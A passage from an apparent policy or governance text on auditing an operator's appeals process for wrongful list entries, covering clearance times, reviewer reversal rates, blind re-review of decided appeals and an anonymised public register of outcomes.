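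The operator should measure the time to clear an entry from the complaint to the correction of the last copy. It should report both the average and how long the slowest tenth of cases take, because some people may wait for months even when the average is short. It should also report how many cleared people return to the list within a year, and how many of those return without new evidence, a number that should be close to zero.

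Comparing how often each reviewer reverses decisions can show whether the result depends on who reads the appeal. The operator has to assign cases at random, or one reviewer may get easier ones. The operator also has to wait for enough appeals, because two equally strict reviewers with 80 each could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. A gap that lasts for months is more worrying, but it doesn't show which reviewer is right.

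To find out whether reviewers decide appeals correctly, a third person would have to decide a sample of the same cases again without seeing the earlier results. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for appeals that the platform granted. Refused appeals need this check at least as much, because some may have come from innocent people. Managers should not make the average reversal rate a target, since reviewers could meet it without becoming more accurate.

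*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Outsiders could then see whether 50 successful appeals involving one rule had led the operator to change it. The register would have to leave out names and other identifying details, or it would spread the accusations people had appealed to have removed.
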